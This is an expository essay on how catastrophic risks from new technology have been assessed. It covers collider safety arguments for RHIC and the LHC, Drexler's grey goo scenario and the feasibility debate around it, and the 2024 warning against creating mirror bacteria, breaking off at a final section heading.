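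The case that RHIC could not make a black hole at first seemed overwhelming. Gravity between particles is so weak that, by the reviewers' estimate, a collision there would fall short of the compression needed to make one by a factor of 10²². But theorists were also exploring the idea that space has extra dimensions too small to notice, which could make gravity much stronger at short distances. In some versions of this idea, the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, could make black holes. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) observes that these advances in string theory undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's original assurance.

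### Collisions that nature has already made

Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce. Piet Hut and Martin Rees used them in 1983 to assess vacuum decay. If N natural collisions have caused no disaster, the chance of disaster in each is unlikely to be much more than 1/N. For an experiment that makes n similar collisions, the upper bound is therefore roughly

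p ≤ n / N

Hut and Rees estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions of iron nuclei had happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, which gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so Jaffe and colleagues calculated a weaker bound of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ for collisions between gold nuclei.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) made the same comparison for CERN in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so much of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, and it needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match a head-on LHC collision of 14 × 10¹² electronvolts. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least that energy have hit the Earth since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors, so cosmic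 rays have already produced the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes on the Earth alone.

The comparison is not exact, because the products of the collisions move at different speeds. A new particle made in a head-on collision may be almost at rest and stay in the Earth, whereas one made by a cosmic ray will move at close to the speed of light and may pass through the Earth or break up on the way. This difference matters for strangelets and black holes, but not for a vacuum bubble, which would spread whatever its initial speed.

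Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon as evidence against dangerous strangelets. It has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike the iron in its surface directly. About 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have happened there at energies like those of an earlier Brookhaven accelerator, and the Moon is still made of ordinary matter. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz considered that strangelets made on the Moon's surface might move too fast to survive, so they used cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Some strangelets from those collisions would move slowly, drift into newly forming stars and convert them, and each conversion would look like a supernova. From the low rate of supernovae, they calculated an upper limit on the risk of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of RHIC operation.

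That argument also has a loophole. A strangelet that lasted slightly longer than a ten-millionth of a second would decay in space before reaching a star, but might do damage inside a collider. Jaffe and colleagues replied that such special assumptions weaken the evidence for safety but don't make a dangerous strangelet more likely. They were right, but their case then depended more on the theory of strange matter, which nobody could calculate precisely.

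### Planets that leave no witnesses

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, identified a more general weakness, the observation selection effect. All observers will find that their own planet has survived, however common such disasters are. So the Earth's long history does not even rule out that vacuum decay strikes a typical region of space every 10,000 years and that we have been extraordinarily lucky.

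We can assess the risk from strangelets and black holes by looking at bodies whose destruction we would have survived. None of the other planets in the solar system has collapsed in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars more than 10 billion years old. A vacuum bubble is harder to exclude this way because it expands at the speed of light, so it would destroy us before we could see any region it had already destroyed.

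Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation. If catastrophes strike each region at random, once every τ years on average, the chance that a region remains untouched for a time t is e^(−t/τ). Observers should then find themselves on planets with formation dates distributed as

f*(t) ∝ f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the time from the Big Bang to the planet's formation and f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form. Frequent catastrophes would leave most observers on planets that formed early. If τ were a billion years, for example, a planet that formed four billion years before ours would have been about 55 (e⁴) times as likely to last long enough to have observers. The Earth formed rather late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom used estimates of when habitable planets form to conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion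 years.

They then used the Brookhaven review's claim that nature triggers such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators could. Dividing one per billion years by a thousand gave an upper bound of 10⁻¹² per year on the risk from accelerators.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the physicist Adrian Kent disputed both steps. A strangelet or an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not yet exist, so the years before a planet forms should not count as time when it was at risk. Without those years, we cannot infer anything from the formation date about how often planets are destroyed. This objection is sound for most of the catastrophes on Tegmark and Bostrom's list. It is much weaker for vacuum decay, the case for which they most needed the argument, because vacuum decay would permanently ruin a region whether or not it already contained planets.

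Kent's second objection, which is harder to answer, was that on sufficiently cautious assumptions the Brookhaven evidence shows only that accelerators are a tenth as dangerous as nature, not a thousandth. Using a tenth would raise the bound from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁰ per year. He also denied that 10⁻¹² was "reassuringly small" when the loss would include all future generations.

### Black holes that fail to evaporate

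Most physicists expected any black hole made at the LHC to vanish almost immediately. Stephen Hawking had calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and shrink, and the smallest should disappear in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. A simpler argument is that if two particles can merge into a black hole, quantum mechanics should allow it to decay back into similar particles. But nobody had observed Hawking's radiation, and some theorists had proposed using the LHC to test for it, so it was awkward for a safety case to assume that the radiation existed.

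Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked what would happen if Hawking radiation did not exist. Most of the black holes would get an electric charge from the quarks that formed them. Charged black holes from cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, where they would have been accumulating for billions of years without visible harm. Only neutral ones could pass through. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge but never evaporate, although both processes depend on similar quantum effects.

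They also analysed this unlikely case. How fast a neutral black hole would grow depends on the distance beyond which gravity behaves normally, with no influence from extra dimensions. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to seriously harm the Earth. If it is larger, the black hole might grow faster, so evidence of safety has to come from denser objects.

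A white dwarf is the remnant of a star, with roughly the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. It is dense enough to stop fast black holes that would fly through our planet. Cosmic rays hitting white dwarfs would have made such black holes, and the black holes would have consumed the stars, but astronomers observe white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Their survival rules out dangerous black holes if the distance is greater than about 1.5 nanometres. The two arguments overlap between 1.5 and 20 nanometres, so together they cover every possible distance.

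Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide another check. Their magnetic fields weaken incoming cosmic rays, so Giddings and Mangano also considered black holes made by neutrinos, which magnetic fields do not affect, or made in a companion star and captured afterwards. Where the physics was uncertain, they chose the values least favourable to safety, assuming that black holes would grow as fast as plausible in the Earth and as slowly as plausible in a dense star. The survival of distant stars is also largely free of the selection effect, because people on Earth would survive to notice if white dwarfs kept disappearing.

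### When the safety argument itself is wrong

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but they gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, and objects that this estimate is much more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

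P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its own reasoning is correct. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

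or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Almost all of it comes from the second term. With the world's population at 6.5 billion, as it was when they wrote, the expected number of deaths would rise from 6.5 to about 6,500.

Serious errors happen in physics. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb exploded with the force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had left out the reactions of lithium-7, an ingredient that supplied most of the energy. The fallout reached Rongelap Atoll and killed one of the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Ord and colleagues chose this example because the designers were leading physicists who knew that a mistake could be deadly. They also noted that RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the selection effect in its safety case. Dar's argument about supernovae had about 30 steps, and a one in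 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere.

The Brookhaven review seems to contain an error. The mass and size it gives for a RHIC collision imply that the compression falls short by a factor of about 10³³, not 10²² as the review states. The error makes black holes look easier to produce than they are, so correcting it strengthens the case for safety.

The slip also shows why the last quantity in the formula, P(X | not A), matters. A flawed proof of safety does not make an accident likely. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example would be only about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues acknowledged that P(X | not A) was the hardest number to estimate, and thought the LHC's defenders needed a substantive argument that it was low.

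Jaffe and colleagues had already given part of such an argument. They wrote that no limit is possible if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics, and they saw no reason for the laws of nature to break down in conditions only slightly different from familiar ones. Dar and colleagues similarly wrote that somebody can always invent a special hypothesis to defeat a safety argument. The size of the error also matters. The Castle Bravo prediction was wrong by a factor of two to four, for a device built to explode. To ignite the air, a bomb would have had to heat it to about a hundred thousand times the temperature Bethe expected.

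Ord and colleagues recommended separate lines of argument, so that one can hold if another fails, rather than concluding that every experiment is too dangerous to run. They praised Giddings and Mangano for providing such arguments. Three independent arguments, each with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, would all fail only once in a billion cases. The arguments about evaporation and electric charge are not fully independent, because both rely on similar quantum principles. The argument from white dwarfs is more independent, because it assumes that those principles have failed and relies on the observed ages of stars.

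## Self-replicating nanomachines and reasoning from physical limits

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that hypothetical machines he called assemblers might destroy life on Earth. Assemblers would be of molecular size and would build things by bringing reactive molecules together in exact positions. An assembler that could build another assembler would be a replicator, and replicators loose in the wild might consume living things to make more of themselves. Nanotechnologists came to call this scenario "grey goo".

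Drexler argued that self-replicating molecular machines must be possible because living cells already are such machines. Every cell contains ribosomes, which build proteins by joining small molecules in a set order, and a bacterium can copy itself from simple nutrients. He also argued that designed replicators need not share the limits of evolved ones. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, quotes his analogy with early transistor computers, which soon outperformed the best vacuum-tube computers because their components were superior. He expected early artificial replicators to outperform the most advanced organisms in the same way. He wrote that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

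### Thirty-six doublings

To show how fast replicators could multiply, Drexler estimated that the parts of one would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, then raised the figure to a billion to leave a wide margin for error. *Engines of Creation*, in a passage reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, assumes that the machine places a million atoms per second, so it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

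A single replicator working for ten hours (36,000 seconds) would make 36 copies. But each copy also makes copies, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds:

N = 2^(36,000/1,000) = 2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

If the atoms are mostly carbon, 69 billion of these machines would weigh only about a milligram. After 38 hours of unbroken doubling, they would outweigh the Earth, which is impossible because they would run out of material long before then. The arithmetic also leaves out the energy they would need, the heat they would give off and the time they would take to spread.

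Drexler's replicator would copy itself no faster than the quickest bacteria, which divide every 15 to 20 minutes. By the same arithmetic, bacteria should have buried the Earth billions of years ago, but they run out of food, other organisms eat them, and each kind can digest only certain things. The danger of grey goo therefore depends much less on exponential growth than on the claims that a designed replicator could eat almost anything and that nothing in nature could stop it. Drexler supported neither claim with a calculation.

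### What exploratory engineering can show

Drexler later called his method exploratory engineering. In *Radical Abundance* (quoted on Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes* page), he describes it as the study of products "that cannot yet be delivered" and distinguishes it from science, which seeks new knowledge, and from ordinary engineering, which delivers new products.

Drexler uses the rocket as his model case, according to Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009). In the early twentieth century nobody could build a large aerospace vehicle, but engineers understood the physics of rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. Those who studied the question were therefore confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

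An analysis of this kind can show that a design breaks no known physical law and, with wide enough margins, that some version of it should work, but not whether or when anybody will build it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published his theory of space rockets in 1903, and the first satellite reached orbit in 1957. The delay depended on metalworking, war and government budgets, which nobody could have predicted from the rocket equation.

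Tsiolkovsky also had an advantage that Drexler lacked, because small rockets had flown for centuries and worked on the same principle as large ones. Cells are a less helpful example for Drexler's machines. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* (2004), the physicist Richard Jones accepted that cells prove advanced nanotechnology possible in principle, but noted that their design is quite different from the scaled-down mechanical engineering Drexler proposed. Proteins are soft and work in water, where molecules constantly jostle them, while Drexler wanted stiff, dry parts made of something like diamond. Existing life is much better evidence that a replicator could be built from known biochemistry, as mirror bacteria would be.

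Drexler applied the method most thoroughly in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book about molecular manufacturing. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson thinks little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong, though he criticises Drexler's other books for going well beyond physical science. Grey goo comes from Drexler's 1986 book, and according to Open Philanthropy, he considers his analysis there more uncertain than his later work.

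### Limits from food, distance and heat

Fourteen years later, Freitas (2000) published the first systematic estimate of the factors that the earlier arithmetic had left out. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, he assumed that omnivorous replicators could exist and calculated how fast they could consume the biosphere, a process he called global ecophagy.

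Self-replicating nanomachines would mainly consume living things, which supply both carbon and energy. Living things are about 23 per cent carbon by weight, compared with 0.03 per cent for ordinary rock, which also contains very little usable energy. Freitas estimated that the simplest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. With unlimited access to food, the descendants of one such machine could take up all the carbon in living things in just over two hours.

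Distance alone would slow them far more than that. Replicators carried from a single site by wind at 10 metres per second would need several weeks to reach the whole planet. They could cover it in about 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced release sites, but somebody would have to distribute them deliberately. Scarce elements would also slow replication. The designs Freitas examined needed much more sulphur than living things contain, which could make each copy take up to 41 times as long. He thought designers could avoid some shortages by choosing other materials.

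Waste heat imposes a stricter limit. If the machines may warm the Earth's surface only to a temperature T, the shortest time in which they could convert the biosphere is roughly

t = Q / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

Q is the total heat the replicators release, R is the Earth's radius and P is the sunlight the surface absorbs. The term 4πR²εσT⁴ is the heat the surface radiates to space at temperature T, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and ε, the surface's emissivity, is close to 1. Freitas took the mass of all living things as 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and assumed 100 million joules of waste heat for each kilogram, so Q is 5 × 10²³ joules. A surface 4 °C warmer than normal would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it absorbs from the Sun. Dividing Q by this difference gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. Faster replicators would heat the planet more, so people could detect them sooner.

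That value of Q looks too high. Freitas puts the chemical energy in the whole biosphere at about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat he assumes, and any sunlight the machines used would have warmed the ground anyway. With a fifth of the heat, the machines could finish in about four months for the same 4 °C of warming. The limit also depends on how much heat the machines waste. Drexler had suggested that a thousandth as much waste heat might be possible in theory, and by Freitas's table the job would then take about 14 hours. Freitas knew of no design that could be that efficient, and he doubted that early machines would be much more efficient than enzymes.

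Replicators could produce less heat by working slowly, but plants would then grow back. Freitas estimated that the machines would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter each year to outpace the regrowth. He also considered replicators that grew on methane and carbon dioxide at the bottom of the sea before coming ashore, and others that floated in the air and blocked sunlight. He concluded that in every scenario he examined, careful monitoring could detect the replicators early.

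Detecting the replicators would not stop them, though. The defences Freitas had in mind also required advanced nanotechnology, so his reassurance applies only if the defenders are about as capable as whoever built the replicators. He was more convincing when he argued that a machine able to digest every kind of living matter was highly unlikely to arise by accident, because its design would have to be so intricate.

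### Smalley and Drexler on feasibility

The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes (hollow molecules of carbon), denied that anyone could build an assembler. The subtitle of his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, gives "never" as the answer to how soon such robots will appear. He had two main objections. An assembler would need many tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would cling to the finger that carried it.

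Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces their exchange, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, and chemical bonds would hold each molecule's atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes also do precise chemistry without fingers.

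Smalley replied that if assemblers worked like enzymes, they would need water and so could not make anything unstable in it. In his view, this excluded silicon, steel and most other key materials of modern technology. If assemblers worked without water, he argued, they would require a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries, and he asked Drexler to describe it.

Drexler answered that he meant a factory with computers, conveyors and positioning devices but no enzymes or living cells. The machinery would bring molecules together at chosen points and keep them apart everywhere else, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a pair of molecules gave the wrong product, the designer would choose different molecules or make a different product.

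Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but usually not the one you want, because all the atoms involved have to move along a particular path. He expected the list of reactions that would work reliably to be "very, very short". He also accused Drexler and his allies of having "scared our children".

Drexler had the better of the argument about fingers, since Smalley stopped relying on them and turned to water. Smalley's claim about water was also weak because, as Drexler pointed out, chemists already make diamond and nanotubes from vapour. In a letter of June 2004, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim. But Smalley's last objection was good, because it takes experiments to find out how many reactions a machine could carry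 out reliably just by positioning molecules, and Drexler had only calculations.

Later reviewers did not settle whether Drexler's machines could work. A 2004 article in The New Atlantis claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against his version of nanotechnology. The Royal Society said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, though Open Philanthropy points out that its report gave the subject only two pages. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but did not think they could yet be used to predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of real systems. It recommended funding experiments.

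Even if Drexler had won his debate with Smalley outright, he would not have shown that grey goo was possible, because he was defending factories that receive prepared ingredients and work under controlled conditions. Neither man described how a replicator could operate outdoors, where it would have to find its own fuel and raw materials, break down wood, soil and flesh, and keep its parts working in rain and dirt.

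### Factories that cannot run wild

In a 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that manufacturing with machines that do not replicate themselves would be simpler and more efficient. Drexler compared the product they had in mind to a desktop printer, a bulky box with a fan and small rubber feet.

A factory like this could still make the parts for another factory, so production could grow exponentially. But it would stop unless people kept supplying its ingredients, power and instructions. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that nobody had a practical reason to do the difficult engineering a free-living replicator would require. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the scenario "an obsolete distraction", while noting that no physical law forbids it. He explained that he had sketched it in 1986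 because he feared readers would be so taken with the benefits of nanotechnology that they ignored the risks. He still thought he had been right to raise the dangers, but wished he had picked a less catchy name.

This is a good argument against an accident, since manufacturers are unlikely to accidentally release a machine they never needed to build. It is much less reassuring about someone who wants to cause harm. Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that somebody would probably try to make grey goo eventually. He and Drexler thought other dangers were more likely and more urgent, especially cheap mass production of weapons and the arms race that might follow.

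### Why the worry faded

Public concern peaked in the early 2000s, after the computer scientist Bill Joy warned about nanotechnology in *Wired* in 2000 and Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller about it, in 2002. Concern then declined, although no experiment had shown that free-living replicators were impossible. No one has ruled them out by calculation either, as physicists did for igniting the atmosphere. Freitas's limits affect how fast replicators could spread and how easily people could notice them, but not whether anyone could make them.

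One good reason for the decline was that Drexler had changed his position. Another was that the technology did not arrive. By 2015 the United States was spending more than $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology, but almost none of that research was aimed at molecular manufacturing, and Open Philanthropy found no focused effort to develop it. Drexler blamed the lack of progress partly on scientists who had dismissed the idea to protect their field from the fear of grey goo. Jones thought progress was slow mainly because the science is hard.

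Open Philanthropy found no consensus on whether molecular manufacturing is feasible. Most of the people it consulted thought some form of it was plausible in principle, and Jones and the scientist Adam Marblestone considered a grey goo catastrophe distant and perhaps unlikely. But it interviewed only five people, including Drexler and Phoenix, and the report's author had worked with Drexler.

In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2022) still judged that both the risks and the benefits might be significant, but he considered the problem less urgent because so little money was going into developing the technology. He based the profile largely on Open Philanthropy's review and one other report, so it adds little independent evidence. Low investment is a reason to expect no replicators soon, but investment could rise within a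 few years. Even then, the people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought progress would be very unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless a government developed the technology in secret.

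## Mirror bacteria, a warning issued before the organism exists

Drexler never explained how a replicator could find food and survive outdoors, which ordinary bacteria already do. A mirror bacterium would be made of mirror images of the molecules in an ordinary one, and it would be just as alive. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 researchers argued in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, because people, animals and plants might have little defence against them.

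### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules exist in two forms that have the same atoms and bonds but are mirror images of each other. Chemists call such molecules chiral. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) compares the two forms to a left and a right hand, which do not match if you lay one on top of the other with both palms facing up.

When a molecule has two mirror-image forms, living things mostly use only one. Their proteins contain left-handed amino acids, and their DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. There are a few exceptions, such as the right-handed amino acids in bacterial cell walls. Nobody knows how this arrangement arose. Some small molecules, including water and glycerol, are achiral, which means they are identical to their mirror images.

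Handedness matters because the large molecules in cells work by fitting together. For example, people can taste left-handed glucose but cannot use it as food, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. In a cell where everything was reversed, mirror enzymes would fit mirror sugars. The laws of chemistry treat left and right almost exactly alike, so the cell should work as well as an ordinary one. Existing life could not evolve into it, because evolution proceeds in small steps and all the molecules would have to change together.

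### Researchers who changed their minds

In 1992 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life" (quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*). But the first thorough analysis of the risk was a later 299-page technical report. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), many of whom had helped to write the report, summarised its findings in *Confronting risks of mirror life*.

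Some of the signatories had wanted to make mirror cells. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* describes a $3 million grant that the US National Science Foundation awarded in 2019 to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Recipients of the grant later signed the warning. The biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had hoped to help create mirror life. Adamala's laboratory had taken preliminary steps when biosecurity experts began asking her group about the project, according to a USA Today report reproduced in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. The 38 signatories also included specialists in immunology, ecology and plant biology, and most of them were initially sceptical that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk.

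Their change of mind makes it hard to dismiss the warning as the work of outsiders who disliked the research. However, they changed their minds because of an argument, not a new experiment on a mirror organism, so the change adds no evidence beyond that argument.

### Food without handedness

The argument starts with whether a mirror bacterium could grow outside a laboratory. *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, can get its nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur from simple achiral ions. Cooper and Sweere (2026) report in *Microbial Primer* that it can also live on a single achiral source of carbon, in some cases at concentrations as low as 20 micrograms per litre. Biologists have measured this in ordinary bacteria, and it is about as safe as any inference in biology that, by symmetry, a mirror *E. coli* would grow equally fast on the same food.

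It is less certain that the bacterium would thrive in a pond or a field. Soil, fresh water and animal tissues contain achiral food, but a mirror bacterium would have to compete for it with ordinary bacteria that can eat many other things. Some of the molecules around it might also be toxic to it. Cooper and Sweere cite limited research in which mirror molecules harmed ordinary bacteria only at concentrations higher than those in nature, and they want further study. They expect a mirror bacterium to grow more slowly than its competitors at first, though it might later evolve a broader diet.

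Critics therefore object that it might grow too slowly to be dangerous. Cooper and Sweere reply that what matters is the balance between births and deaths. If b is the rate at which bacteria divide and d the rate at which they die, a population that starts at N₀ grows as

N = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

A population of slow-growing bacteria still increases if the cells divide more often than they die. A bacterium that divided once a day, about seventy times more slowly than *E. coli* at its fastest, would have about a trillion descendants after 40 days if none of them died. As with Drexler's replicators, the doubling stops when the food runs out. The reply therefore depends on how much achiral food there is and on whether a mirror bacterium would escape most causes of death.

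### Viruses, grazers and pond water

Viruses called bacteriophages kill more bacteria than anything else does. A bacteriophage injects its genes into a cell, and the cell's machinery reads them and makes more viruses. A mirror cell could not read those genes, so Cooper and Sweere consider it effectively immune. This inference is also strong, because it follows from how enzymes handle DNA and RNA.

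The evidence about single-celled grazers, which swallow and digest bacteria, is less direct. Their digestive enzymes fit ordinary molecules, and mirror molecules last unusually long in nature. In one experiment, researchers could still detect a strand of mirror DNA after a year in pond water, while ordinary DNA lasted only a day. But mirror bacteria might not last as long as their molecules, because drying, heat, cold and hunger would kill them much as they kill other bacteria. Grazers might also evolve the ability to digest them.

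The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop whose participants listed among the open questions whether mirror bacteria would survive in natural environments and how vulnerable they would be to predators. One participant also warned of survivorship bias. Biologists know mainly about organisms that succeeded in nature, and these may be a poor guide to how a new one would fare.

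### Immune systems that work by shape

Human immune cells carry receptors that bind to molecules common among bacteria and trigger inflammation and other defences. Virtually all the molecules these receptors are known to detect are chiral, so the mirror versions should usually fail to fit. The slower part of the immune system makes antibodies, which can bind to almost any shape. But it normally needs signals from the faster part, and it needs immune cells to cut up the invader's proteins and display the pieces.

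Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted being cut up and did not reliably provoke antibodies. These experiments tested single molecules, and nobody has exposed an immune system to a whole mirror cell.

Several defences might still work. *Mirror Image Biology* (Kamat, 2025), a set of slides for the same workshop, lists some that do not depend on handedness, including reactive forms of oxygen and certain small proteins that attack bacteria, though these might act more slowly. Some direct evidence also suggests that antibodies could help. The anthrax bacterium surrounds itself with a capsule made from a right-handed amino acid. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2026) describes a vaccine that provoked antibodies against this capsule and helped immune cells swallow the bacteria. *Beyond the immune system countermeasures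 for mirror life* (Wang, 2026) reports that mice have also made antibodies to short mirror proteins attached to other molecules, but nobody has shown that those antibodies protect the mice.

These results show that immune systems can detect mirror molecules to some extent. Imperiale and Casadevall still doubt that the remaining antibody response would be enough, because the most effective responses require the body to cut up proteins and display the pieces. The remaining protection also depends on how the defences are connected. If, for illustration, each of three defences still worked one time in ten, the body would clear an infection about 27 per cent of the time if any one defence were enough, but only once in a thousand if all three had to work in sequence. Cooper and Sweere say the real arrangement is too complex to model with confidence.

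Cooper and Sweere look at people born with parts of the immune system missing. One inherited disorder disables many of the receptors that detect bacteria, and another prevents cells from displaying pieces of protein. Both cause severe infections from early life, and at least 40 per cent of patients die despite aggressive treatment. Cooper and Sweere expect mirror bacteria to evade more immune defences than either disorder disables.

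The comparison is useful, but the bacteria differ. Those that infect these patients can eat all the usual nutrients, and many have toxins or other adaptations that fit human cells. Mirror toxins probably wouldn't fit. Experts at a British roundtable in January 2025 concluded that nobody knows how far this loss of virulence would offset the mirror bacteria's escape from immunity, according to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025). They added that even a little growth could be harmful, because the bacteria would take up oxygen, nutrients and space, much as a cancer does.

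### From an infection to an extinction

Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system usually kills them. Adamala and colleagues infer that mirror bacteria would get in the same way and might then multiply unchecked. Animals and plants also rely on chiral molecules to detect microbes, so one kind of mirror bacterium might infect an unusually wide range of species. Hosts, travellers and ocean currents could carry it around the world.

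The researchers wrote that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They argued only that this is possible, and their claim is narrower than the claim in some headlines that mirror microbes could end all life on Earth. They gave no probability. According to IFLScience, Kay said there was not yet enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

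The steps are not independent, which makes the risk harder to judge. Escape from viruses, grazers and immune systems would all come from the same mismatch in handedness, so multiplying three small probabilities as if they were unrelated would be wrong. But every step also requires the bacteria to grow, so a serious shortage of food or an unexpected toxin would prevent all the later steps.

An ordinary pandemic is unlikely to cause human extinction, partly because the disease would have to reach nearly everyone. A mirror bacterium established in soil and water could infect people who had never been near an infected person, and it might also damage crops and wild plants. Human extinction would not necessarily follow, because some places might be too cold, dry or poor in nutrients for the bacterium, and some people might live behind filters with stored food and effective drugs.

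A few existing antibiotics should work against mirror bacteria, because they are achiral or contain both mirror forms. Cooper and Sweere name fluoroquinolones and sulphonamides. But the immune system normally clears the bacteria that an antibiotic leaves behind, and patients whose immune systems cannot do this can die even when the drug is potent. No one could treat whole forests or oceans. The researchers wrote in the technical report, which Hanks quotes in The Debrief, that releasing mirror bacteriophages might reduce the bacteria's numbers but had "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm.

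### A distant technology and useful chemistry

Estimates of when anyone could make a mirror bacterium range from ten years to several decades. Adamala and colleagues wrote that it would take "at least a decade". Researchers estimate that it would take ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. Participants in the British roundtable thought it would more likely take decades and called the task "extremely difficult if even possible". They wanted preparations to be proportionate to the low likelihood and long timescale.

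People who favour acting now reply that there may be no later opportunity. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that there are few reliable early warning signs and that containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. This is a good reason to agree on rules early, but it does not make the organism more likely to be dangerous. Kalra and colleagues did not test whether it would be dangerous, and took the biologists' assessment as sufficient reason to plan.

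A ban could also obstruct useful work. Mirror molecules resist the enzymes that break down ordinary drugs, so they may last longer in the body, and mirror DNA might store data for long periods. The British roundtable warned that this research could stop if governments banned everything called mirror life. Adamala and colleagues had already recommended no new restrictions on most of this research. They wanted to prohibit attempts to create the organism, along with a few components that would bring researchers too close to creating it. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which research to restrict. A limit on long strands of mirror DNA, for example, would affect data storage.

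The organism itself offers smaller benefits. Mirror bacteria might produce mirror drugs cheaply, but chemists can make the same molecules without the bacteria, and their methods are improving.

### Agreement on a ban, disagreement on the danger

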